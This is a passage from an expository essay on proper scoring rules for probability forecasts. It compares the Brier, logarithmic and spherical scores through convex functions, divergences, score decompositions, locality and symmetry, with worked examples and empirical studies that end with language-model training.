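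Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, use almost the same proof for auctions and other settings where somebody has to be paid to reveal what they know. They also show that when the possible beliefs form a convex set, as the full range of probabilities does, a rule is proper if nobody can gain by slightly misreporting their belief, so larger misreports don't need to be checked.

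### Three rules from three bowls

For the Brier score, start from G(p) = Σ pⱼ² − 1. Its slopes are G'ᵢ(p) = 2pᵢ, so G'(p)·p = 2Σ pⱼ², and the formula gives

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² − 1,

which is Brier's sum of squared errors with a minus sign.

The logarithmic score comes from G(p) = Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. The slopes of G are ln pᵢ + 1, so G'(p)·p = G(p) + 1. In the formula for the score, every term except ln pᵢ cancels, so S(p, i) = ln pᵢ.

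The spherical score comes from taking G to be the Euclidean length of the probability vector, G(p) = ‖p‖ = √(Σ pⱼ²). The partial derivatives of G are pᵢ/‖p‖, and G'(p)·p = ‖p‖ cancels G(p), so S(p, i) = pᵢ/‖p‖.

A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, cloud 0.3 and sun 0.1. The squares of these probabilities sum to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the square root of that sum is 0.678.

| What happens | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
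| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain (0.6) | −0.26 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Cloud (0.3) | −0.86 | −1.20 | 0.44 |
| Sun (0.1) | −1.26 | −2.30 | 0.15 |
| Expected score if honest, G(p) | −0.54 | −0.90 | 0.68 |

The columns have different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

The spherical score is the slope of G, with no correction, because doubling every entry of p doubles ‖p‖. Border proves a version of the theorem that uses only functions with this doubling property, so the score is always a slope. According to Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, Marschak pointed out in 1959 that the logarithmic score, ln pᵢ, is not the slope of Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which has slope ln pᵢ + 1. Hendrickson and Buehler replied in 1971 that it is the slope of Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/Σ pₖ). The two functions agree whenever the probabilities add up to 1, so both versions of the theorem are right.

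### Entropy and divergence

The negative of G is called the *entropy* of the rule. It is the penalty an honest forecaster expects, and it measures how uncertain the belief is. For the logarithmic score it is Shannon's entropy, −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. For the Brier score it is 1 − Σ qᵢ², which is the probability that two independent draws from q would differ. For the spherical score it is −‖q‖. Under all three rules, entropy is highest when the outcomes are equally likely and lowest when one of them is certain.

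Because G is convex, extra information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster at 50 per cent runs a test that is equally likely to move them to 80 or 20 per cent. Under Brier's P, their expected penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.32. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) defines this expected fall in entropy for any proper rule. For the logarithmic score, it is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

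The *divergence* d(p, q) is the expected score lost by reporting p while believing q:

d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − G'(p)·(q − p).

In the picture, it is the vertical gap at q between the bowl and the line that touches it at p. For the Brier score the gap is the squared distance Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². For the logarithmic score it is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The spherical loss depends on an angle. If θ is the angle between p and q, drawn as arrows from the origin, then

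d(p, q) = ‖q‖ − (p·q)/‖p‖ = ‖q‖(1 − cos θ).

Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, has this formula in an equivalent form. (The 2005 version of Gneiting and Raftery divides by ‖q‖ where it should divide by ‖p‖, which can make the loss negative.)

Suppose the forecaster in the table reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead of the honest (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The expected loss is 0.08 under the Brier score, 0.157 under the logarithmic score and 0.038 under the spherical score, for which the angle between the two vectors is about 19 degrees. Swapping the belief and the report leaves the Brier loss at 0.08 but lowers the logarithmic loss to 0.120 and raises the spherical loss to 0.046. A divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. Savage showed that for two outcomes a divergence is symmetric only if it is a multiple of (p − q)².

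For small misstatements, every smooth rule behaves like the Brier score. With two outcomes,

d(p, q) ≈ ½G''(q)(p − q)²,

where G'' is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope of the bowl changes. This is why shading a report was such cheap insurance for the risk-averse expert, and switching to another smooth rule would not have cured it. Waghmare and Ziegel print ¼ in place of ½ in their general version, but that looks like a slip. The Brier penalty for a single event, (p − x)², has G(q) = −q(1 − q) and G'' = 2, and its divergence is exactly (p − q)², so the constant must be ½. Dawid has ½ as well.

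### Splitting up an average score

Divergence and entropy also explain why a forecaster's average score is good or bad. In 1973 Murphy split the average Brier score into components, and the same approach works for every proper rule. The split is easiest to follow when scores are written as penalties.

Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Let pₖ be the probability stated in group k, oₖ the frequency with which the event then happened, and o the overall frequency. Within a group, the average penalty is what someone who believed oₖ would expect from reporting pₖ, namely the entropy of oₖ plus d(pₖ, oₖ). A forecaster who said o every time would have an average penalty equal to the entropy of o, and the same reasoning makes this the average of the entropy of oₖ plus d(o, oₖ). Subtracting one from the other gives

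average penalty = average of d(pₖ, oₖ) − average of d(o, oₖ) + entropy of o.

Waghmare and Ziegel call these terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating probabilities that don't match the frequencies. Discrimination is the credit for telling the days apart, and uncertainty is the difficulty of the forecasting problem, which is the same for everyone forecasting those days.

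Say a forecaster gives rain an 80 per cent chance on 40 days and a 20 per cent chance on 60 days. It rains on 28 of the 40 and 12 of the 60, so the frequencies are 0.7 and 0.2, and the overall frequency is 0.4. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score,

miscalibration = 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0² = 0.004
discrimination = 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060
uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240.

The average penalty is 0.004 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.184. Overconfidence on the 40 days added very little to this forecaster's penalty, and learning to tell the days apart better would help far more. With the logarithmic score, the average penalty is 0.011 − 0.128 + 0.673 = 0.556. Someone who said 40 per cent every day would have no miscalibration and no discrimination, which illustrates Brier's point that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful.

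The split is harder to estimate on real data. If forecasters state many different probabilities, most groups contain only a few days. In a group of one, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so the forecaster looks badly calibrated but very good at discriminating. Analysts used to merge neighboring groups, but the result depended on how they merged them. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the frequencies by assuming only that they never fall as the stated probability rises, so analysts don't have to choose the groups.

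### Infinite penalties and endless outcomes

McCarthy and Savage considered only finitely many outcomes. Savage also required every score to be finite, deliberately excluding the logarithmic score. Hendrickson and Buehler's 1971 proof included the logarithmic score and covered continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature. Gneiting and Raftery, in a 2005 report published as a journal article in 2007, extended the theorem to any kind of outcome that can be assigned probabilities, including whole weather maps. Their proof uses integrals instead of sums and still takes only a paragraph.

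They could keep it that short largely because of the regularity condition, which in general allows an expected score of −∞ for a dishonest report but never for an honest one. The logarithmic score needs this allowance because, with two outcomes, its bowl has slope ln(p/(1 − p)), which becomes infinite at both edges. The vertical line at p = 0 gives a score of −∞ if it rains. But a report that scored +∞ when it rained would, as Waggoner notes, be a best report for everyone who gave rain any chance at all.

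The theorem also assumes that the permitted beliefs form a convex set: if two beliefs are permitted, so is any average of them. Many natural families of beliefs aren't convex. The average of two bell curves, for instance, usually isn't a bell curve. Frongillo and Kash prove that a client who knows an expert's belief is a bell curve still can't use an otherwise improper rule, because any rule that is proper for such a family extends to one that is proper for all the averages as well. The same is true for people who only think in whole percentages.

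The theorem guarantees that every proper rule comes from a convex function, but not that every convex function yields a proper rule. Waggoner proves that when forecasters may report any probabilities, every convex function does yield at least one rule, and all the rules it yields are proper. They are strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex. Experts probably knew this already, but Waggoner could find no formal proof. The function can be odd. For example, it can be the number of outcomes to which a belief assigns zero probability. The resulting rule awards one point for each outcome the forecaster calls impossible, but gives a score of −∞ if one of those outcomes happens. This rule is proper but not strictly proper.

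Some convex functions give unusable scores when the client restricts the reports. For example, if the logarithmic bowl is squeezed to cover only reports from 25 to 75 per cent, with vertical edges at both ends, a report of 25 per cent would score −∞ if it rained and +∞ if it stayed dry. Excluding the two end reports solves the problem. In general, the only infinite score the touching surface may produce is −∞, and only for an outcome the report rules out.

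### Rules as bundles of yes-or-no decisions

McCarthy's stallholder had a single decision to make, so the weatherman's pay depended only on which side of 62.5 per cent the report fell.

In 1989 Schervish showed that, for two outcomes and under some technical conditions, every proper rule combines the losses from such decisions. A client with threshold t should take a precaution when the chance of rain is above t. The stakes can be scaled so that this client loses t by taking an unnecessary precaution and 1 − t by failing to take a necessary one. The forecaster's penalty under a proper rule adds up the losses of many such clients, with thresholds spread between 0 and 1.

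The weights follow from the formulas for the two edge heights. Differentiating them gives

dS(p, rain)/dp = (1 − p)G''(p)
dS(p, dry)/dp = −pG''(p),

and adding up the changes gives

S(p, rain) = S(1, rain) − ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t)G''(t) dt
S(p, dry) = S(0, dry) − ∫₀ᵖ t G''(t) dt.

If it rains, the forecaster's penalty is 1 − t for every client whose threshold t was above the report, because those clients did nothing. If it stays dry, the penalty is t for every client whose threshold was below the report. The weight on clients with threshold t is G''(t), which is never negative for a convex G. (Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 version has −G'', which is another slip.) The rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has positive weight.

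On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, the weight G'' is 2 at every threshold. This gives a report of 0.7 a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50 per cent and about 101 at 1 per cent. The spherical weight is 1/(t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2), which falls from about 2.8 at 50 per cent to 1 at 0 and 100 per cent. The zero-one score has all its weight at the 50 per cent threshold.

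Gneiting and Raftery argue that a rigorous version of Savage's form covers more rules than Schervish's form, because Schervish's conditions restrict how a rule may treat a report exactly on a threshold. Schervish had thought his own form was more general.

The bundle also lets us compare two forecasters without choosing a rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. They double the losses so that the area under the curve is the average Brier penalty, and the weights have to be halved to match. For solar-flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was below the Korean Space Weather Agency's, so the American forecasts did better under every proper rule. When two curves cross, the ranking can depend on the weights.

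## If all three rules reward honesty, how do they differ?

Under any strictly proper rule, the true probabilities have the best expected score, so someone who always reports them will come first in the long run. In practice, nearly every forecast is somewhat mistaken, and propriety does not determine which of two mistaken forecasts is worse. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that when nobody reports the true probabilities, different proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Choosing between the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores therefore means deciding which mistakes matter most.

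### Which mistakes cost most

With two outcomes, the weights G''(t) on clients' thresholds determine the cost of a mistake. Suppose the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster reports p. The error changes a client's decision only if the client's threshold t lies between p and q, and that client then expects to lose |q − t|. Adding up these losses gives

d(p, q) = ∫ |q − t| G''(t) dt, over the thresholds between p and q.

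The Brier weight is constant, the logarithmic weight grows towards 0 and 100 per cent, and the spherical weight peaks at 50 per cent.

Say the true chance is 0.7, and two forecasters report 0.5 and 0.9. Both are wrong by 0.2, but the cautious report misleads clients with thresholds between 50 and 70 per cent, and the bold one misleads clients between 70 and 90 per cent. In the middle of those two ranges, the logarithmic weights are 4.2 and 6.3, and the spherical weights are 2.7 and 1.8. The expected scores are:

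| Report | Brier's P (lower is better) | Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) | Spherical reward (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 (true chance) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The two mistaken forecasters tie under the Brier score, but the cautious one does better under the logarithmic score and the bold one does better under the spherical score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that this happens whenever the true chance is above one half and the two reports miss it by the same amount in opposite directions, provided the higher report is below 1.

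Machete also shows that under the logarithmic score, a report further from the true chance can beat a closer one on the other side of it. If the true chance is 0.7, a report of 0.5 scores better on average than one of 0.87, although 0.87 is closer. The spherical score has the opposite tendency, and a report of 0.95 scores better on average than one of 0.5, although 0.5 is closer.

The spherical score does not always favor the bolder forecast. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasts have the right center, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.5. The wider forecast scores better under the logarithmic score and the continuous version of the Brier score, and the two tie under the spherical score. Machete's result does not apply here because the two errors are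 not mirror images.

The rules differ most over rare events. Reporting 0.01 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent adds exactly as much to the expected Brier penalty as reporting 50.99 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent. The first error adds about 185 times as much as the second to the expected penalty under the logarithmic score, and about a third as much under the spherical score. An insurer who relied on the first report would charge a hundredth of the fair premium, so the logarithmic score is a much better guide to the insurer's losses. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would hardly care about either error.

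### Why only the logarithmic score is local

With three or more outcomes, the rules also differ in which of the stated probabilities they use. A scoring rule is *local* if the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Suppose one forecaster reports (0.5, 0.5, 0), another reports (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the first outcome happens. Their logarithmic scores are equal, because both gave that outcome a probability of 0.5. The second forecaster does better under the other two rules, with a Brier penalty of 0.375 against 0.50 and a spherical reward of 0.82 against 0.71. Those rules penalise the first forecaster for putting all the remaining probability on one wrong outcome.

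The logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that is local. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this for lists of outcomes in 1966. The result is usually named after Bernardo, who used it in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) to argue that choosing experiments for the information they are expected to yield is a special case of maximizing expected utility.

For a list of outcomes, the proof is short. Write the local score as sᵢ(pᵢ), and assume that each function sᵢ is smooth. Take someone whose belief q gives every outcome some chance. If this person starts from an honest report and moves a little probability from outcome j to outcome i, the expected score changes at the rate qᵢsᵢ'(qᵢ) − qⱼsⱼ'(qⱼ). If that rate were not zero, a small move in one direction or the other would raise the expected score. A proper rule therefore needs

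qᵢ sᵢ'(qᵢ) = qⱼ sⱼ'(qⱼ).

With at least three outcomes, we can hold qⱼ fixed and vary qᵢ, letting the other outcomes absorb the difference. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. Since we can make qⱼ as small as we like, x sᵢ'(x) must equal the same constant, a, for every x between 0 and 1 and for every outcome. Integrating a/x gives

sᵢ(x) = a ln x + bᵢ.

The constant a must be positive if the rule is strictly proper. The amount bᵢ depends only on what happens, so it does not affect which report is best. (The result holds even without the smoothness assumption.)

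The proof fails for two outcomes because qᵢ can't vary while qⱼ stays fixed. Every two-outcome rule is local, since the chance of rain determines the chance of no rain. On a single yes-or-no event, all three rules rank forecasters in the same order, by the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over several events.

### Should a score be local?

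Bernardo argued that in judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability placed very close to the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable. Bayes' theorem provides a more concrete argument for locality. If you start out trusting two forecasters equally, your odds between them should become the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio, so a lead of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that no other rule is consistent with this way of weighing experts.

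Du mainly objects that under other rules, one forecaster can give the actual outcome a much higher probability than another and still get a worse score. Suppose two forecasters report (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995), and the first outcome happens. The first forecaster gave it a hundred times the probability that the second did, but has a Brier penalty of 1.62 against 1.50. Du calls a rule "implausible" if such reversals are possible however large the ratio of the two probabilities is. The spherical score is less prone to them when there are few outcomes. With three outcomes, a reversal is possible only if the ratio is below √2, or about 1.41. With m outcomes the limit is √(m − 1), so there is no limit for continuous quantities.

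One defense of the Brier score is that it adds up separate yes-or-no scores, one for each outcome. The first forecaster told everyone whose plans depended on the second outcome that it was 90 per cent likely, and it didn't happen. If a client cares about those people too, it is reasonable to count that error. In an exam, where only the right answer matters, Bickel expects students to find such a reversal unfair, and their objection would be reasonable.

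For continuous quantities, Du adds that the logarithmic score gives the same comparison whatever scale the forecasters use. Restating two forecasts of wind speed as forecasts of its cube multiplies both probability densities at the observed value by the same factor, so the difference between their logarithmic scores stays the same. Under the other rules, changing the scale can reverse the ranking.

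But the logarithmic score has a serious practical drawback. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the penalty is infinite, and no number of good forecasts can make the average finite again. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), in a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give something extremely improbable a probability of zero. He also thought the rule was far too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities.

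An infinite penalty is appropriate if the forecaster means exactly zero, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But people often write 0 when they mean "under half a per cent". A client can deal with this by barring reports below, say, 0.1 per cent, and the logarithmic rule remains strictly proper for anyone whose beliefs fall within the permitted range. This does not answer Selten's complaint about small probabilities, which concerns what forecasts are for.

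The logarithmic score can also reward a forecast without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that entrants in a 2005 forecasting challenge in Southampton stated probability densities for quantities that could take only certain values. A density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough interval, so entrants could improve their scores by adding tall, artificial spikes at those values. Scoring the probabilities of the possible values instead removes the problem.

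### Symmetry

Selten wanted a rule for comparing theories with experimental results. He thought it should be *neutral*, meaning that the expected loss from using theory A when theory B is true should equal the expected loss from using B when A is true. The logarithmic score is not neutral, because swapping the two theories can change the expected loss.

Savage's earlier result, that with two outcomes only multiples of the Brier divergence are symmetric, has a short proof. If d(p, q) = d(q, p), the formula for the divergence gives

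2(G(q) − G(p)) = (G'(p) + G'(q))(q − p).

Differentiating with respect to q and rearranging gives

G'(p) = G'(q) − G''(q)(q − p).

For fixed q, the right-hand side is a straight line in p. The slope of G therefore changes at a constant rate, so G'' is constant and the divergence is ½G''(p − q)². Selten extended the result to any number of outcomes by adding two mild conditions to propriety and neutrality: scores do not change when the outcomes are relabeled, or when an outcome that everyone considers impossible is added.

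Neutrality is harder to accept when one of the theories treats an outcome as certain. The Brier score penalises calling an event impossible when its chance is 1 per cent exactly as much as giving it a 1 per cent chance when it is impossible. Most people who have to prepare for disasters would consider the first mistake much worse.

The spherical score isn't neutral, but it satisfies a weaker geometric condition that Friedman proposed in 1983. Reports closer to the forecaster's belief must have better expected scores, under some valid measure of distance. The Brier score meets this condition with ordinary straight-line distance, and the spherical score meets it with the angle between the two lists of probabilities. Friedman conjectured that no distance would work for the logarithmic score. Nau replied in 1985 that the condition adds little beyond a consistency requirement that is hard to justify,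 and meeting it does seem a weak reason to choose the spherical score.

### Near misses

None of the three rules gives credit for being nearly right. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. One forecaster gave equal chances to 20 and 21 degrees, and another gave equal chances to 20 and 30. They get the same Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores because all three rules treat 21 and 30 as equally wrong. Meteorologists have proposed *distance-sensitive* rules since at least 1969 because a forecast off by one degree is usually more useful than one off by ten.

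For numerical quantities, their most popular rule is the *continuous ranked probability score*. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and y is the value that occurs, the penalty is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier penalties for every question of the form "Will it be at most x degrees?" The two forecasters above get penalties of 0.25 and 2.5 degrees. For a forecast of a single value, the penalty is the absolute error. The rule is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean, but Du objects that a forecast gets its best score when the outcome falls at its median, even if the forecast ruled that value out. For example, if a forecaster spreads half the probability evenly between 8 and 12 degrees and the other half evenly between 28 and 32, the penalty is 4.7 degrees when the temperature is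 20 but 5.2 when it is 10. I would not want to use this rule to decide which of two rival theories is true, but it may suit a power company whose costs rise with every degree of error.

A different way to use the neighborhood of the outcome is to relax the definition of locality. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, let the score depend on the forecast's probability density at the observed value and on a fixed number of its derivatives there. They find new proper rules when the highest derivative is of even order, but none when it is odd. The simplest is the Hyvärinen score, a penalty that for a density f and observed value x equals

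(ln f)''(x) + ½((ln f)'(x))².

Multiplying f by a constant adds a constant to ln f, and that constant disappears on differentiation. Statisticians can therefore score a model even if they know its density only up to an unknown factor, which is often very hard to calculate. The Hyvärinen score isn't distance-sensitive, and its appeal is mainly computational. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) develops a similar theory for discrete outcomes, in which the analyst specifies which outcomes count as neighbors.

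### How often the rankings change

In many settings the choice of rule makes little difference. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford midterm exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. Ranking the students by total Brier score instead of total logarithmic score barely changed the order, with a rank correlation of 0.991 (1 means identical rankings). On single questions the correlation fell as low as 0.906. The logarithmic score determined the students' marks, so they had good reason to avoid probabilities of zero, which probably made the rules agree more than they otherwise would.

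Agreement was weaker in an experiment that Staël von Holstein published in 1970. In it, 72 people forecast stock prices using five possible outcomes and received Brier scores. The rank correlation between Brier and logarithmic scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 in individual sessions and was 0.86 for scores averaged over all ten.

The Brier and logarithmic scores ranked two forecasters in opposite orders in the solar-flare data that Dimitriadis and colleagues studied. On 577 days in 2016 and 2017, the Korean Space Weather Agency had an average Brier penalty of 0.184 for forecasts of flares of class C1.0 or above, which includes minor flares, against 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin. But Dublin's average logarithmic penalty was 0.587, while the Korean agency's was infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to what then happened. Dublin's forecasts were also better for clients with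 thresholds up to about 30 per cent, while the Korean forecasts were better for those with thresholds above 50 per cent.

Stronger flares occurred on only 3.5 per cent of 431 days. NICT, a Japanese service that issued only probabilities of 0 or 1, had by far the best Brier score for these flares, but its logarithmic penalty was also infinite. Luck may explain some of its lead, since there were only about 15 days with such flares, but a forecaster who never expresses doubt can evidently still get a good Brier score.

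Similar disagreements arise when developers use scoring rules to train language models. The logarithmic score became standard partly because it is local, so it doesn't require adding up squared probabilities over every possible text, which developers can't do. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoided that sum by scoring one word or word fragment at a time. When they trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the logarithmic score gave the best results and the Brier score the worst, though they used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the logarithmic score. Switching to the Brier or spherical score late in training improved the translations. In one such run, the Brier and spherical scores rose while the logarithmic score fell markedly.
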